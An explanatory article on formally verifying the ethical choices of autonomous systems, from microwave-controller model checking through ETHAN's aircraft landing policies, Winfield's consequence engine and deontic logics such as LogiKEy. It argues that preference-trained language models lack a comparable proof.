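# Formal verification of machine ethics, and why preference-trained language models have none

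## What would it mean to prove that a machine acts ethically?

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research in which people try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Formal verification, an older discipline within computer science, means showing by mathematical proof or exhaustive checking that a system, as described, satisfies a precisely stated requirement. From about 2005, a small group of researchers combined the two by writing ethical rules for robots and other autonomous systems in logic and proving that the systems' choices followed them. Today's language models learn how to behave from examples and feedback, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for any of them.

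How much is missing without a proof that a machine acts ethically depends on what such a proof establishes, which is easiest to see in a machine with no ethics.

### A machine with four states

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes formal verification as assessing whether a formal description of a system satisfies a specification in formal logic. This takes a specification that states the requirement in a formal language, an equally exact description of the system, and a method for deducing from the two whether the system meets the requirement.

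Consider the controller of a microwave oven. The door is open or shut and the heater is on or off, which makes four states, and the oven must never enter one of them: door open, heater on. In temporal logic, a logic with operators for time, an engineer can write this as

□¬(open ∧ on)

where □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The description of the system is a table of how the controller responds to events. The forbidden state needs no row unless some entry leads to it.

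| Present state | Someone moves the door | Someone presses start | Someone presses stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut, off | open, off | shut, on | no change |
| shut, on | open, off | no change | shut, off |
| open, off | shut, off | no change | no change |

Suppose an engineer tests the oven with a thousand sequences of twenty events each and sees nothing wrong. There are 3²⁰ such sequences, about 3.5 billion, and a cook could go on to a twenty-first event. She can check every run with less work. Starting with the door shut and the heater off, she lists the state each event leads to, does the same for each new state, and stops when no new state turns up. The search ends after three states and nine table entries. None of the entries is the forbidden state, so no run of any length can reach it.

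Suppose a programmer mistakenly lets the start button work while the door is open. The same search then reaches the forbidden state and returns the path to it, which is to move the door and then press start. A tester who always shuts the door first would never see the fault. In a controller with thousands of states, the path to a forbidden state can be so long and odd that no tester thinks of trying it.

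Testing still has an advantage, because the tester handles the actual oven and latch, while the search covers only the table. If the door sensor sticks and reports "shut" when the door is open, the table is wrong, and the proof is still valid but doesn't describe the real oven. The simplified description on which a proof runs is called an abstraction, and every proof about a physical machine depends on one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, concede that no model of the real world can be exact. They therefore verify what a program chooses, given its beliefs about its surroundings, and leave the real-world effects of the choice to other kinds of analysis. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by philosophers and engineers, expect testing to stay crucial wherever real devices and interactions are involved.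 They add that testing can cover many more scenarios than formal proof, though less exhaustively.

### Model checking and deductive proof

The search through the oven's table is a small case of model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system, or of a finite model of it. Logicians write M ⊨ φ to mean that the model M satisfies the property φ. When a run violates the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. The method is popular with engineers because counterexamples show them where to look. It is hard to apply to large systems because each additional yes-or-no fact about the system doubles the number of conceivable states, and thirty such facts give more than a billion.

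In a deductive proof, the engineer writes the system itself as a logical formula, ψ, and derives the property φ from it (⊢ ψ ⇒ φ) without listing the system's states. The oven's controller starts in a safe state, and each rule, applied in a safe state, leads to another safe state, so the controller is always safe. The same argument would work if the oven had a timer that could hold any number, whereas a naive search through its states would never finish. But a person or a theorem-proving program has to find the proof, which takes ingenuity, and a failed attempt may mean that the system is faulty or only that nobody has found the proof yet. In practice, people combine the methods. Fisher and colleagues, for example, check one decision-making program at a time and then use deduction to combine the results into theorems about the whole system.

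A verifier, meaning any procedure that approves or rejects systems, is sound if it never approves a bad system and complete if it never rejects a good one. The thousand test runs are a complete verifier, because a failure seen in testing is a real failure, but they are not sound. An inspector who approves only ovens whose door physically breaks the heater's circuit is sound but not complete, because he rejects ovens that achieve the same safety in software. The exhaustive search of the oven's table is both sound and complete. When lives depend on the result, the verifier should be sound, even though this often means engineers reject good designs.

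"Bad" here means only "in violation of the specification". An oven whose heater never comes on satisfies □¬(open ∧ on) perfectly.

### Whether the requirement is the right one

The dead oven passes verification but is useless, because the engineer forgot to require that it ever heat anything. Verification checks only that a system meets its specification. Checking that the specification describes what people want is a separate task, called validation, and neither can replace the other.

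Validation, which takes some care for an oven, is most of the difficulty for ethics. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that a good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors, but moral behaviour has no clear task specification. People disagree about whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if that makes its owner's errands late. Well-known dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, have no settled answer that a specification could record. Even the form of an ethical requirement is unsettled. Charisi and colleagues consider a set of legal or formal rules, a collection of test scenarios, and a statistical envelope around a large body of test cases, and conclude that none is clearly best.

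One response is to let the people affected state their values and then approve a readable list of them. Dennis and Fisher answer with a case from their own laboratory, a smart home they had programmed to reason by the principle of double effect. This doctrine from Catholic theology covers acts that have both good and bad consequences. It requires, among other things, that the good outweigh the bad and that nothing bad serve as the means to something good. The programmers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and gave the lights being on a value of −1, because electricity costs money.

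They then considered a fire at night. The residents can leave only if they can see, which requires the lights to be on. The balance is favourable, at +9. But having the lights on counts as bad and is a causal means to the escape, so the doctrine as encoded ruled out the evacuation.

The program applied its rules correctly. Its list of values was short enough for anyone to read, yet the people who wrote it missed what followed from it. They could not agree at first on how to repair the example, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, which would take it out of the causal chain. They conclude that stakeholders' approval does not make a system correct, and that researchers should also prove properties about scenarios where the right answer is obvious, such as that the house evacuates whenever there is a fire, by day or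 by night. The value of such a proof depends on which scenarios the researchers choose, but this one would have caught the fault.

### Which machines have an ethics to verify

The field still uses the philosopher James Moor's distinctions between kinds of ethical machine. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design but don't weigh right against wrong. Examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and an aircraft device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality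 and free will, and normal adult humans are the standard example.

The oven is an implicit ethical agent, a kind of machine engineers have long verified. Research on verified machine ethics concerns explicit agents. Dennis and Fisher reason that since these systems are not full moral agents, whoever develops or deploys them is responsible for making sure they reason ethically. This does not require a machine with a conscience. Allen and colleagues set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and ask only how to get it to act as if it were a moral agent.

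Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and describes an explicit agent as one that has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, summarise the explicit category more strictly, as machines whose normative premises can be found directly in their programming or reasoning process. The stricter reading is the useful one for verification, because a proof needs premises that somebody can write down, and a machine that only behaves as if it had principles provides far fewer of them.

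Moor wanted people to judge a robot's ethical competence empirically rather than prove it. They would compare its decisions with human ones or, better, ask it for justifications. If these were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, its competence would be "inductively established" for that area of decisions. People come to trust one another's judgment in roughly this way, but it is much weaker evidence than checking every run.

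How a machine acquires its ethics also matters. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls an approach top-down when a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, defines how the system evaluates actions. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns or evolves by exploring courses of action and being rewarded for praiseworthy ones. Hybrids combine the two, though writers use the word for different arrangements. Charisi and colleagues, for instance, suggest a fixed policy for decisions that could lead to a person's death, and preferences learned from the owner for decisions about the owner's autonomy.

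Top-down systems are well suited to formal verification because their rules are already symbolic and logicians have decades of practice with symbolic programs. For purely bottom-up systems, Dennis and Fisher think that formal verification "may currently be beyond our capabilities", and recommend testing. The usual methods can handle learned rules expressed in symbols, but not learned content with no symbolic representation. Charisi and colleagues describe a system by Anderson and Anderson that learned from pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other, with whole numbers for the degree of harm, benefit or respect for autonomy in each. It extracted an explicit rule from these cases, and formal methods can be applied to that rule.

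A designer who has a machine learn ethics from data still has to choose a moral outlook, because someone must decide which features of the data the system uses. If those features include the consequences of actions but not the motives behind them, much of a moral theory is already built in.

Preference training, which shapes much of the behaviour of current language models, is mainly a bottom-up method. People or other models compare a language model's responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, to make the preferred kind of response more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

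The resulting models can discuss almost any moral question fluently, so they fit Moor's looser description of an explicit ethical agent fairly well. They fit the stricter one badly because their parameters do not contain a list of premises that someone could extract and give to a model checker. The early systems had proofs, but these covered only a handful of rules in situations that their designers could list in advance. Some critics conclude that nobody should rely on learned ethics because nobody can verify it. Under Moor's inductive standard, the lack of a proof would not settle the matter, and how much it should count is still disputed.

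## How were the ethical choices of robots and aircraft verified?

Most of the early work on verifying ethical agents came from a group around Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher at the University of Liverpool, who worked with roboticists in Bristol. They moved a robot's ethical decisions into one small program and verified that program, rather than trying to prove the whole robot ethical. They wrote the program in a language close to logic and had a model checker try every combination of facts that the program could receive.

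The idea of a separate ethical component came from weapons research. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) credits the first implementation to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor sat between the part of the system that proposed actions and the weapon. When a proposed action involved lethal force, it gathered evidence about the situation in logical form and compared it with prohibitions and obligations from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any action that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. If the action passed, the governor looked for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

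All of this depended on identifying legitimate targets. Arkin's group assumed that the system could do this "despite the fog of war", and in their case studies they specified the legitimate targets in advance. Arkin later adapted the design to monitor conversations between carers and patients with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles. That governor intervenes with a remark or a gesture when, for example, voices rise.

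A governor suits formal verification because engineers can check it without checking the rest of the robot. But a governor that can only veto options is of little use to an aircraft running out of fuel, which has to come down somewhere even if every option breaks a rule. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues therefore had the governor rank the available options and allow an unethical one only when nothing better remained.

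### From a list of beliefs to an exhaustive search

The group writes the decision-maker as a BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions from explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in a list of statements about the surroundings, such as "the brakes have failed", and it may be false. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A program can have all three without having a mind. These terms are useful because a logical formula can refer to the entries directly. For example, B p means "the agent believes p".

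The programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. In one plan for an uncrewed aircraft, the trigger is a new goal, to avoid a collision. The guard is the condition that the aircraft is in its emergency-avoidance phase and has no route yet. In the body, the agent requests a route that turns right, follows it and waits to see whether the danger passes. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, picks a plan whose guard is true and carries out the next step. It passes instructions such as "follow this route" to control software of the kind that ordinary aircraft already have, and never moves the rudder directly.

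The group checks such an agent with a set of tools called Model Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL). It combines a Java toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends an existing model checker for Java. The public MCAPL code includes the ethical programs described below, so other researchers can rerun the checks.

AJPF needs no hand-written table like the oven's because it runs the agent program itself, on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take a different branch. An engineer replaces the sensors with a short piece of code that can supply any combination of the facts the agent reacts to. AJPF supplies one combination and runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a state AJPF has already examined. It then returns to the last point where information came in and tries a different combination,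 repeating this until it has tried them all. During these runs, it checks whether the required formula holds.

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, the slides for a 2023 talk, Dennis gives the example of an agent with two rules: if it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows it. AJPF tries all four combinations of these beliefs to check that the agent will try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. This could fail when the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because both rules then apply and a careless programmer may not have specified which takes priority.

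The property concerns only what the agent believes and what it tries to do, so it still holds if the obstacle is really a shadow or the brakes fail. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had already argued for verifying choices in this way, since no model of the real world is exact. A theorem about choices holds for whatever combination of inputs the world produces. It also covers the part of the machine that is new, since engineers have long-established methods for testing steering and braking but have had no reason to test a machine's judgment about when to break a rule. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues say they can show that an agent acts "for the right reasons", but not that it always does the right thing.

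### An aircraft that must land somewhere

Human pilots work under rules of the air, but everyone expects them to break those rules to save a life. Regulators don't write this expectation down because they assume that a licensed pilot shares society's ethical standards, which they can't assume of a program. Dennis's group built ETHAN, a BDI language with ethical reasoning added, to produce evidence that could support the certification of uncrewed civilian aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) described a prototype, and *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gave the fuller theory.

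For ETHAN, the researchers assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical and already verified against the rules of the air, so ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan for its situation or has tried one that isn't working. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical principles it risks violating. In the prototype, the planner was a stand-in with answers programmed by hand for a few scenarios that the group had worked out with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

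To choose among the labelled plans, the agent needs an ethical policy, which is a finite set of principles ranked by how grave it is to violate each. In symbols the policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is the set and ≥ the ranking, and two principles may share a rank. A principle Eφ means that the agent counts it as unethical to cause φ to be false or to let it become false. For civilian flight the group proposed four principles, which are, from the gravest to the least grave:

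1. do not harm people
2. do not harm animals
3. do not damage the aircraft itself
4. do not damage property

Principles this general must be made specific before an aircraft can use them. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but is harmless in the air. The prototype's programmers therefore wrote a separate list of concrete concerns for each phase of flight. The list for the moments before take-off included "do not collide with airport hardware".

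The policy ranks principles, but the agent has to rank plans, and one plan can violate several principles. ETHAN compares two plans at the gravest rank first, and the plan that violates fewer principles there is more ethical. If both violate the same number, ETHAN compares them at the next rank. Plans that tie at every rank are equally ethical.

One of the group's scenarios illustrates this order. An aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of the airport staff. Going straight on risks hitting another aircraft with people on board, which the policy for this phase ranks as the most serious violation. The agent turns left. That plan violates two principles and going straight on violates only one, but the agent compares numbers only between violations of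 the same rank, so no number of broken lights would make it go straight on.

The order also ignores how serious a violation is. Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan violates a principle, so a small risk to one person counts the same as a large risk to a crowd.

In the emergency landing case, the aircraft is low on fuel and the planner generates possible places to land. Dennis and Fisher describe a version with four plans and the four general principles. The 2013 prototype did not include an empty field as an option, and it used more specific concerns, rated on a scale where 5 is the most serious.

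| Plan | Violates, among the four principles | Violates, in the 2013 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | property | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people in it | people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | property | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
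| Land in an empty field | nothing | not offered |

The aircraft should choose the empty field if there is one. If not, it should choose the road or the field with power lines, and only as a last resort the field with people. Under the four general principles, the road and the field with power lines tie, since landing on either violates only the principle about property. The prototype's longer list breaks the tie. Both plans have one violation at rank 4, but landing in the field with power lines also has one at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

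Each of the four plans may or may not be available, which makes sixteen combinations. The empty field is available in eight of them. In six more it is unavailable, but the road, the field with power lines, or both remain. Of the last two, one leaves only the field with people and the other leaves no plan at all. The researchers used AJPF to run the agent through the combinations and check that it would land on the road only if no empty field was available. They made matching checks for the other plans. Dennis and Fisher class this with the evacuation check for the smart home, because it could have exposed a badly chosen ranking as well as a programming error.

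According to Dennis, the group also ran two other searches. In one, the plans had no content, and AJPF tried every combination of concerns that the plans might violate. The aircraft always picked the least unethical plan. This is the most general of the results because it doesn't depend on a list of landing sites.

The other search fixed the plans and varied whether they worked. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, the uncrewed aircraft makes one, and the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule, a return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft, and an emergency landing, which breaks the rule on flying below 500 feet and also risks hitting both an aircraft and objects on the ground. The checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so each plan could succeed or fail. One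 of the four formulas that Dennis and colleagues verified is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

Here φ₄ is the principle "do not collide with aircraft", the gravest in this scenario. The agent holds the belief concern(φ₄) when its selected plan would violate φ₄, and the belief others_violate([φ₄]) when every plan it has not yet tried violates a principle on the list in square brackets, which here contains only φ₄. The formula means that, at every moment, if the agent believes its selected plan risks a collision with another aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan does too. The agent therefore cannot return to base while the left turn is still untried. The other three formulas have the same form, and the list in each contains the principle in question and every graver one. AJPF checked each formula in 21 to 25 seconds, and the search covered only 54 states.

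Together, the four formulas establish that the agent never accepts a grave violation when a plan with only lighter ones is available. This is a little weaker than "the aircraft always makes the most ethical choice". Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent picks the emergency landing over the return to base. Under the policy this is the wrong choice, since both plans risk a collision with an aircraft and the landing adds two further violations. Yet all four formulas would still hold, because the return to base also violates φ₄, which is on every list. The researchers note that further formulas of the same kind can close the gap.

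In the summary of their 2016 paper, Dennis and colleagues state that they show the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner fails to report the people in a field, the aircraft will land among them without contradicting the theorem.

### Two people and a hole

In Bristol, Alan Winfield and his colleagues were building a governor, the "consequence engine", that simulated each action open to the robot, including the likely movements of nearby people, and scored the results. A person or robot scored 0 for staying safe, 4 for being in a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. When every action left the human equally safe, the robot chose as usual. Otherwise it took the safest action for the human, even if that meant blocking the human's way and colliding with them.

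The researchers tested this with e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and others played humans walking towards a hole. With one "human", the robot diverted it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on noise, which "human" set off first, and whether the robot had time to reach both.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, set out to replace such percentages with proofs. The program on the e-pucks combined several scores, such as the distance to the goal and the danger to each party, into one weighted sum. Dennis and her co-authors rewrote it as a readable filter that considers the parties in order of priority, humans before robots. The filter adds up the severity of the outcomes each action would bring for the humans and keeps only the actions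 with the lowest total. It then repeats this step for the robot, using the remaining actions. If several actions are still left, the robot picks the one that takes it closest to its goal.

Suppose one action leads to a collision between the robot and the human, and another lets the human fall into the hole while the robot stays safe. The human's score is 4 for the collision and 10 for the fall, so the filter keeps the first action and discards the second. The robot's own scores don't affect this choice.

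AJPF needs a finite number of states, so the researchers replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of five squares by five, with the hole in the centre and the robot and two humans in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. On this grid they proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole. A human can fall in when the hole lies between them and the robot, because any straight path would take the robot into the hole first. The search found a real failure, but changing the robot's ethics would not fix it, since the robot had no way of helping.

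They could prove a conditional version for each human. As Dennis later stated it, if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, that human does not fall into the hole. It is surprising that this holds for both humans, because the robot can reach only one of them when they move at the same moment. The property holds because of the layout. The robot cannot detect danger until a human moves, and by then it has already gone to the far corner, the nearest point to its goal that it can safely reach. From there, whenever both humans are in danger, the hole blocks the way to the second one, so there is no safe path and the condition is not met. Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact. The theorem is true, but it gives no assurance about how the robot would choose between two people it could reach.

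For the cases without a safe path, they exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that the first human never falls into the hole and the second falls with probability 0.71875. This is exactly 23/32, as one might expect in a model where all the uncertainty comes from coin tosses.

| | e-puck trials | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human stays out of the hole | about 58% of runs | always |
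| Both humans stay out of the hole | 9% of runs | 28.125% |

The grid figures are exact, while the e-puck figures are rough but describe real robots. The trials showed that the grid predicts rescues poorly. Dennis and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two sets of figures to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can reach any square in a single step. The humans also behave differently, since the e-pucks that played them moved steadily towards the hole, while the humans on the grid toss a coin at each step.

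The researchers then removed the grid and gave the consequence engine four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, defined only by their predicted outcomes. Each action could lead to none, some or all of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. That gives 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, combinations for the four actions together, all of which AJPF explored.

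Unlike the earlier proofs, these needed no conditions about paths. If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ will put the human in the hole, then it predicts the same of every other action. If it selects a₁ and predicts that the robot will fall into the hole, then every other action would put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, or involve the human in a collision. These results show that the engine has the priorities its designers intended. They don't measure how often anyone is rescued, but they are the stronger evidence about the program's ethics because they don't depend on whether a grid resembles a real floor.

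The second result also shows that those priorities don't weigh how severe each harm is, since the engine will send the robot into the hole to avoid a slight bump with a person. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for outcomes that are very bad for the robot and only mildly bad for the human. Other researchers have encoded whole moral theories in richer logics, but this work verified only a strict order of priority.

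### Asimov's laws as a test code

The checks on the consequence engine were also weak because they applied to a rewritten program. The e-pucks ran on Python, which roboticists commonly use, but the verified version was in a new language that had never controlled a robot. Bremner and colleagues, including Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from Python code when the ethical reasoning is mixed in with everything else. In response, they wrote BDIPython, a Python library for BDI agents, and software that automatically translates the ethical part of a BDIPython program into a form that AJPF can run. To make the translation possible, they restricted what programmers may write in a rule. For example, a rule's body may not contain loops.

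The researchers used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the code of ethics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. The researchers wanted a simple, well-known set of rules on which to try the method. They did not defend the laws as a good code, and they pointed out that Asimov gives no way of choosing when two humans are in danger and the robot can save only one.

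The clause about inaction requires more than a veto, because the robot's own planned tasks might not include any that help a human. The new governor therefore has its own planner. If a simulation shows that every task the ordinary controller proposes would let the human get too close to danger, the planner adds three more, each sending the robot to a point on the human's predicted path. The simulator scores these too, and a decision module picks the best task. A recorder logs each step of the reasoning so that people can inspect it later.

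Bremner and colleagues tested the governor on two small humanoid NAO robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One played the human and walked at about two centimetres a second. The other, the ethical robot, walked twice as fast. Object A counted as dangerous and object B as safe. When the "human" stood still and the ethical robot's own goal was A, the robot went to B to protect itself. When the "human" had ordered it to go to A, it obeyed. When the "human" was heading for A, the robot stepped into its path and made it stop. In a further trial, the "human" ordered the robot to go to A and then headed there too. The robot stopped the "human" before carrying out the order. The researchers present each result as a single demonstration that represents several trials.

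The proof had to cover every situation the decision module could face, but the module works with distances, which can take infinitely many values. The researchers therefore dropped the distances and kept only the comparisons. For any two tasks and any law, the checker tries three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or there is no difference that matters. Under the first law, a task is better if the human ends up further from danger. Under the second, it is better if the robot ends up closer to where the human sent it, and under the third, if the robot ends up further from danger.

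AJPF verified one property for each law. The module does not choose a task that leaves the human in greater danger than the alternative. If it chooses a task that is worse for obedience, then the alternative is worse for the human's safety. If it chooses a task that is more dangerous for the robot, then the alternative is worse for obedience or for the human's safety. The paper's formulas for the first and third laws don't match its written explanations, probably because of typesetting errors, so the explanations are the better guide to what the team proved.

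With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the team stopped the search after a week, because the number of possible combinations of answers had grown so much. For each pair of tasks, the module applies three laws with three possible answers each, and two tie-breaking rules, on walking distance and waiting time, with two possible answers each. Two tasks make one pair, which gives up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Three tasks make three pairs, which gives up to 108³, or about 1.26 million.

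The team also tried to prove that the module always selects a task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. AJPF tried every set of answers, including cycles in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. No task is best in such a cycle, and the module is programmed to select none. A robot that did nothing while a human walked into danger would seriously violate the first law.

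But real distances do not form cycles. If path A ends further from the danger than path B, and B ends further away than path C, then A must end further away than C. The team added this as an assumption, which also shrank the search. The model for three tasks then had 1,708,076 states, and AJPF verified all the properties, taking between 64 and 76 hours for each of the three laws. The team argues informally that its comparisons satisfy the assumption. It also suggests running a monitor alongside the robot to raise an alarm if the assumption fails, since the proof would no longer apply.

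Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because the governor's planner adds three. Their own rescue trials make this doubtful, because the module there compared five options (the two objects and the three points on the human's path), and no search covered a choice among five. Going from two tasks to three had already increased the number of states more than a thousandfold, even with the assumption that ruled out cycles. A deductive proof would be a more promising way to extend the result, because any finite set of tasks that can be ranked without ties or cycles has a best member, regardless of its size.

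## How were moral theories turned into logic that a machine can check?

A ranking of harms was enough for an aircraft to choose where to land, but it cannot express the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, or a duty that arises only because someone has broken another duty. Other researchers wrote obligations, and in some cases whole ethical theories, in formal logic so that machines could reason with such distinctions.

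Papers in this field report three kinds of result, all called proofs. A proof of consistency shows that the rules of a theory don't contradict one another. A derivation shows that a verdict, such as "the robot may give the injection", follows from the theory and the facts of the case. A proof of compliance shows that a program obeys the theory on every run. None of these guarantees the others. A consistent theory may not cover injections, and a correct derivation has no effect if the robot's controller doesn't use it.

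### A robot that needs a proof before it acts

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. In the standard version, O p means that p ought to be the case. p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, and p and its negation cannot both be obligatory.

This version has no agents, so "It ought to be the case that the patient gets her medicine" leaves open who has to bring it. The philosopher John Horty developed a deontic logic with agents, in which ⊙₁p means that agent 1 ought to see to it that p, and Δ₁p means that agent 1 does see to it. In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a proof system for Horty's logic in Athena, a program for building and checking proofs.

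A year later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots should "only perform actions that can be proved ethically permissible" in a deontic logic chosen by people. Before each meaningful action, a theorem prover would have to show that the action was at least permissible, using three sets of formulas: the ethical code, general truths (for instance, about the order of moments in time), and facts about the place, such as a hospital's floor plan. If the prover could not settle whether the action was permissible, the robot would stop and wait while people worked on the question with an interactive reasoning program.

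Their example takes place in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. Robot 1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. Robot 2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. In the best outcome, robot 1 leaves the life support on and robot 2 doesn't delay the drug. The researchers tested whether this outcome could be derived from each of four candidate codes.

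| Code | Obligations | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | Robot 1 must end the life support | No |
| O | Robot 2 must not delay the drug | No |
| J* | Robot 1 must end the life support, and robot 2 must delay the drug | No |
| O* | Robot 1 must not end the life support, and robot 2 must not delay the drug | Yes |

Code O contains nothing objectionable, but it doesn't mention robot 1. Robot 1 could therefore end the life support without violating the code, and this one counterexample shows that the best outcome does not follow from O. Code O* gives both robots the right obligations, and if the robots meet them, both patients get proper care.

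That "if" is a premise of the proof, written ⊙₁⊙₁p → Δ₁p for robot 1, with a matching formula for robot 2. It means that whenever a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to p, it does see to p. Bringsjord and colleagues call these doubled obligations "stringent" and leave it to people working with the interactive program to establish that the robots' obligations are of this kind. The derivation therefore helps a hospital choose a code, but it assumes that the robots comply.

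Unlike Moor, the researchers considered successful trials too unreliable a basis for trust, and wanted proofs. They also wanted overseers to be able to follow the reasoning, so they used natural deduction, which makes suppositions and draws out their consequences, as mathematicians do. They avoided resolution, a method common in automated provers, because its proofs are nearly unreadable. They expected speed to be manageable, since an ethical code, its background truths and the local facts would total at most about four million formulas.

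Even so, their logic was too weak to express Asimov's first law. "A robot may not injure a human" has to cover every state of affairs that would injure someone, so the formula must quantify over states of affairs as well as robots and humans. Bremner and colleagues later avoided this problem by reducing each law to a comparison of distances.

### When somebody has already broken a duty

Bringsjord and colleagues admitted a more serious gap. Their robots were to take only permissible actions, but they would work alongside people, who sometimes fail in their duties. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles such failures poorly. In the hospital version of his puzzle, s stands for "Jones performs the life-saving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will".

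1. Jones ought to perform the surgery: O s
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient: O(s → t)
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬s → O ¬t
4. He doesn't perform it: ¬s

This situation is ordinary, and something like it has probably happened. But statements 1 and 2 imply O t, while 3 and 4 imply O ¬t, and the logic does not allow both. Because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a robot that acted on proofs of permissibility could then prove any action permissible, including switching off the life support.

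One repair is to make obligation conditional, so that O(t | s) means that t is obligatory given s. The duty to tell the patient then applies only if Jones operates, and the duty not to tell applies only if he doesn't, so the two no longer conflict. Logicians call such systems dyadic because the operator takes two formulas. They have proposed many of them, but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a paper on the obligations of self-driving cars, lists only a few implemented tools for logics of obligation. One is a dyadic logic in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and propositions as well as objects.

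Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre generalized that approach in LogiKEy, the framework they present in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). They define the operators of each deontic logic in higher-order logic, so the provers already attached to Isabelle/HOL work for every such logic and none needs a new prover. A designer chooses a logic, writes an ethical or legal theory in it and tests the theory on cases. If the logic is unsuitable, the designer switches to another.

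One case comes from European data protection law and has the same structure as Chisholm's paradox. An organisation must process personal data lawfully. It must not erase data it has processed lawfully, and it must erase data it has processed unlawfully. Adding the fact that some data has been processed unlawfully produces a contradiction in standard deontic logic. In a suitable dyadic logic, a program called a model finder can prove the statements consistent by constructing a situation in which they all hold. An automated prover also derives the duty to erase the data.

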